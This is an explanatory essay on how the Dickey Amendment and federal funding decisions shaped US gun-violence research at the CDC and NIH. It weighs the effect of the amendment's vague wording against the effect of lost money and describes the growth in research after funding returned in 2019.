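The economist John Lott, a prominent critic of gun control, disputes the claim that the amendment stopped gun research. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Lott (2019) quoted news organisations that had blamed the amendment for a 17-year moratorium on major studies. He is right that research continued. Stark and Shah's figures imply about 79 publications on guns for every million dollars of federal funding, almost three times the predicted ratio. Their database also covers mainly medical journals, so it misses much of the work by economists and criminologists.

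Many researchers worked without federal money. According to Medical Xpress (2024), a study of publications on gun injuries from 1985 to 2022 found that 47% reported no funding and 11% had CDC funding. Unfunded researchers can analyse existing records cheaply, but they can rarely afford to follow thousands of households for years.

### Vague words or lost money?

In 2011 Congress extended the amendment's wording to other federal health agencies, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH) (Joint Economic Committee, *Gun Violence*). The changes since 1996 allow a rough comparison of the effects of the amendment's wording and of funding.

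| Agency and period | Wording | Money | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC from 1997 | Ban on advocacy | $2.6 million moved elsewhere, with a risk of further cuts | The CDC limited gun research |
| NIH from 2011 | The same ban | No known matching cut | NIH continued to fund gun research |
| CDC in 2018 and 2019 | The same ban, with a clarification | No new money set aside | Researchers expected limited change |
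| CDC and NIH from 2020 | The same ban and clarification | $25 million in the first year | Trials and publications increased |

The comparison suggests that money mattered more. CDC officials told the GAO in 2017 that they had always read the amendment as a ban on advocacy, not on research. They said they had limited gun research because they had lost $2.6 million and had learned that Congress might cut more if the work continued. Clearer wording would not have removed the fear of further cuts, because that fear concerned the subject of the research.

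The officials were explaining decisions from two decades earlier, and an agency would rather say that it lacked money than that it misread the law. NIH is also an imperfect comparison, because gun research is a tiny part of its large budget and because NIH came under the amendment 15 years after the CDC did, once everyone had time to study the wording.

People who worked in the field think the amendment's wording mattered more. Rosenberg said in The Politic's *The Right to Research* that the amendment was a warning to researchers that "we can really harass you". Andrew Morral, who directs a gun-research programme at the RAND Corporation, said in the same article that any study might look like advocacy and that people "didn't feel it was safe to do research". On this account, the vague wording gave Congress an excuse to use its power over the budget, so removing either the wording or the power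 would have weakened the other.

In March 2018 Congress clarified the amendment without repealing it. In a statement accompanying that year's spending law, Congress noted the health secretary's view that the CDC had authority to study the causes of gun violence. Researchers told PolitiFact that calling this a repeal went too far. Congress approved $25 million for gun research in December 2019.

The CDC now interprets the amendment as a ban on political action and other efforts to affect specific gun legislation. This is much clearer than the original wording, but it has not ended the dispute. Gun Owners of America's *Stop Funding Anti Gun Research*, which quotes the CDC's interpretation, accuses both the CDC and NIH of violating the amendment.

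Gun violence research grew after federal funding returned. Funding rose from about $30 million in 2017–2019 to about $150 million in 2020–2022, according to Yale Daily News' *Study shows impact of federal funding on gun violence research*. HealthDay's *U.S. research into gun violence is growing, thanks to new federal funding* reports that clinical trials on gun violence increased by 90% and publications by 86% between the same two periods.

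The new grants cannot explain all of this growth. Research often takes years to publish, so much of the work published in 2020 and 2021 must have begun before the money arrived. Gun deaths also rose sharply in 2020, which would have drawn researchers to the subject. Megan Ranney, a co-author of the study, called federal funding a "motivator and legitimator". If she is right, the decision to pay for gun research encouraged even people who received none of the money.

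Congress can restore a grant programme in one spending bill, but it takes much longer to train replacements for the people who would have entered the field around 2000. A researcher quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health said that in 25 years they had never told doctoral students to become gun researchers.

### How the missing answers affected risk assessment

Florida's law made medical records harder to interpret. If a child's record did not mention guns, the family might not own one, the doctor might not have asked, or the parents might have mentioned a gun that the doctor was afraid to record. Another doctor treating the child for depression years later could easily assume the family had no gun, and so miss the most important precaution, keeping the gun away from the child.

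Federal research lacked explanations more than basic facts. The CDC believed it could still collect data on gun injuries, so the government continued to count deaths. But a count cannot show whether a lock, a law or a doctor's advice would have prevented those deaths. To find out, researchers need trials or studies that compare similar households with and without guns, such as Kellermann's, which had helped start the dispute.

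The missing studies might have helped gun owners argue against some popular restrictions by showing that they save no lives. Dickey came to regret the lost research and told The Huffington Post that he wished "we had started the proper research and kept it going".

The shortage of research also affected the argument over Florida's law. The Eleventh Circuit noted that nobody had claimed routine questions about guns were ineffective. But by 2015, when the case was still in the courts, only seven controlled studies had tested such counselling.
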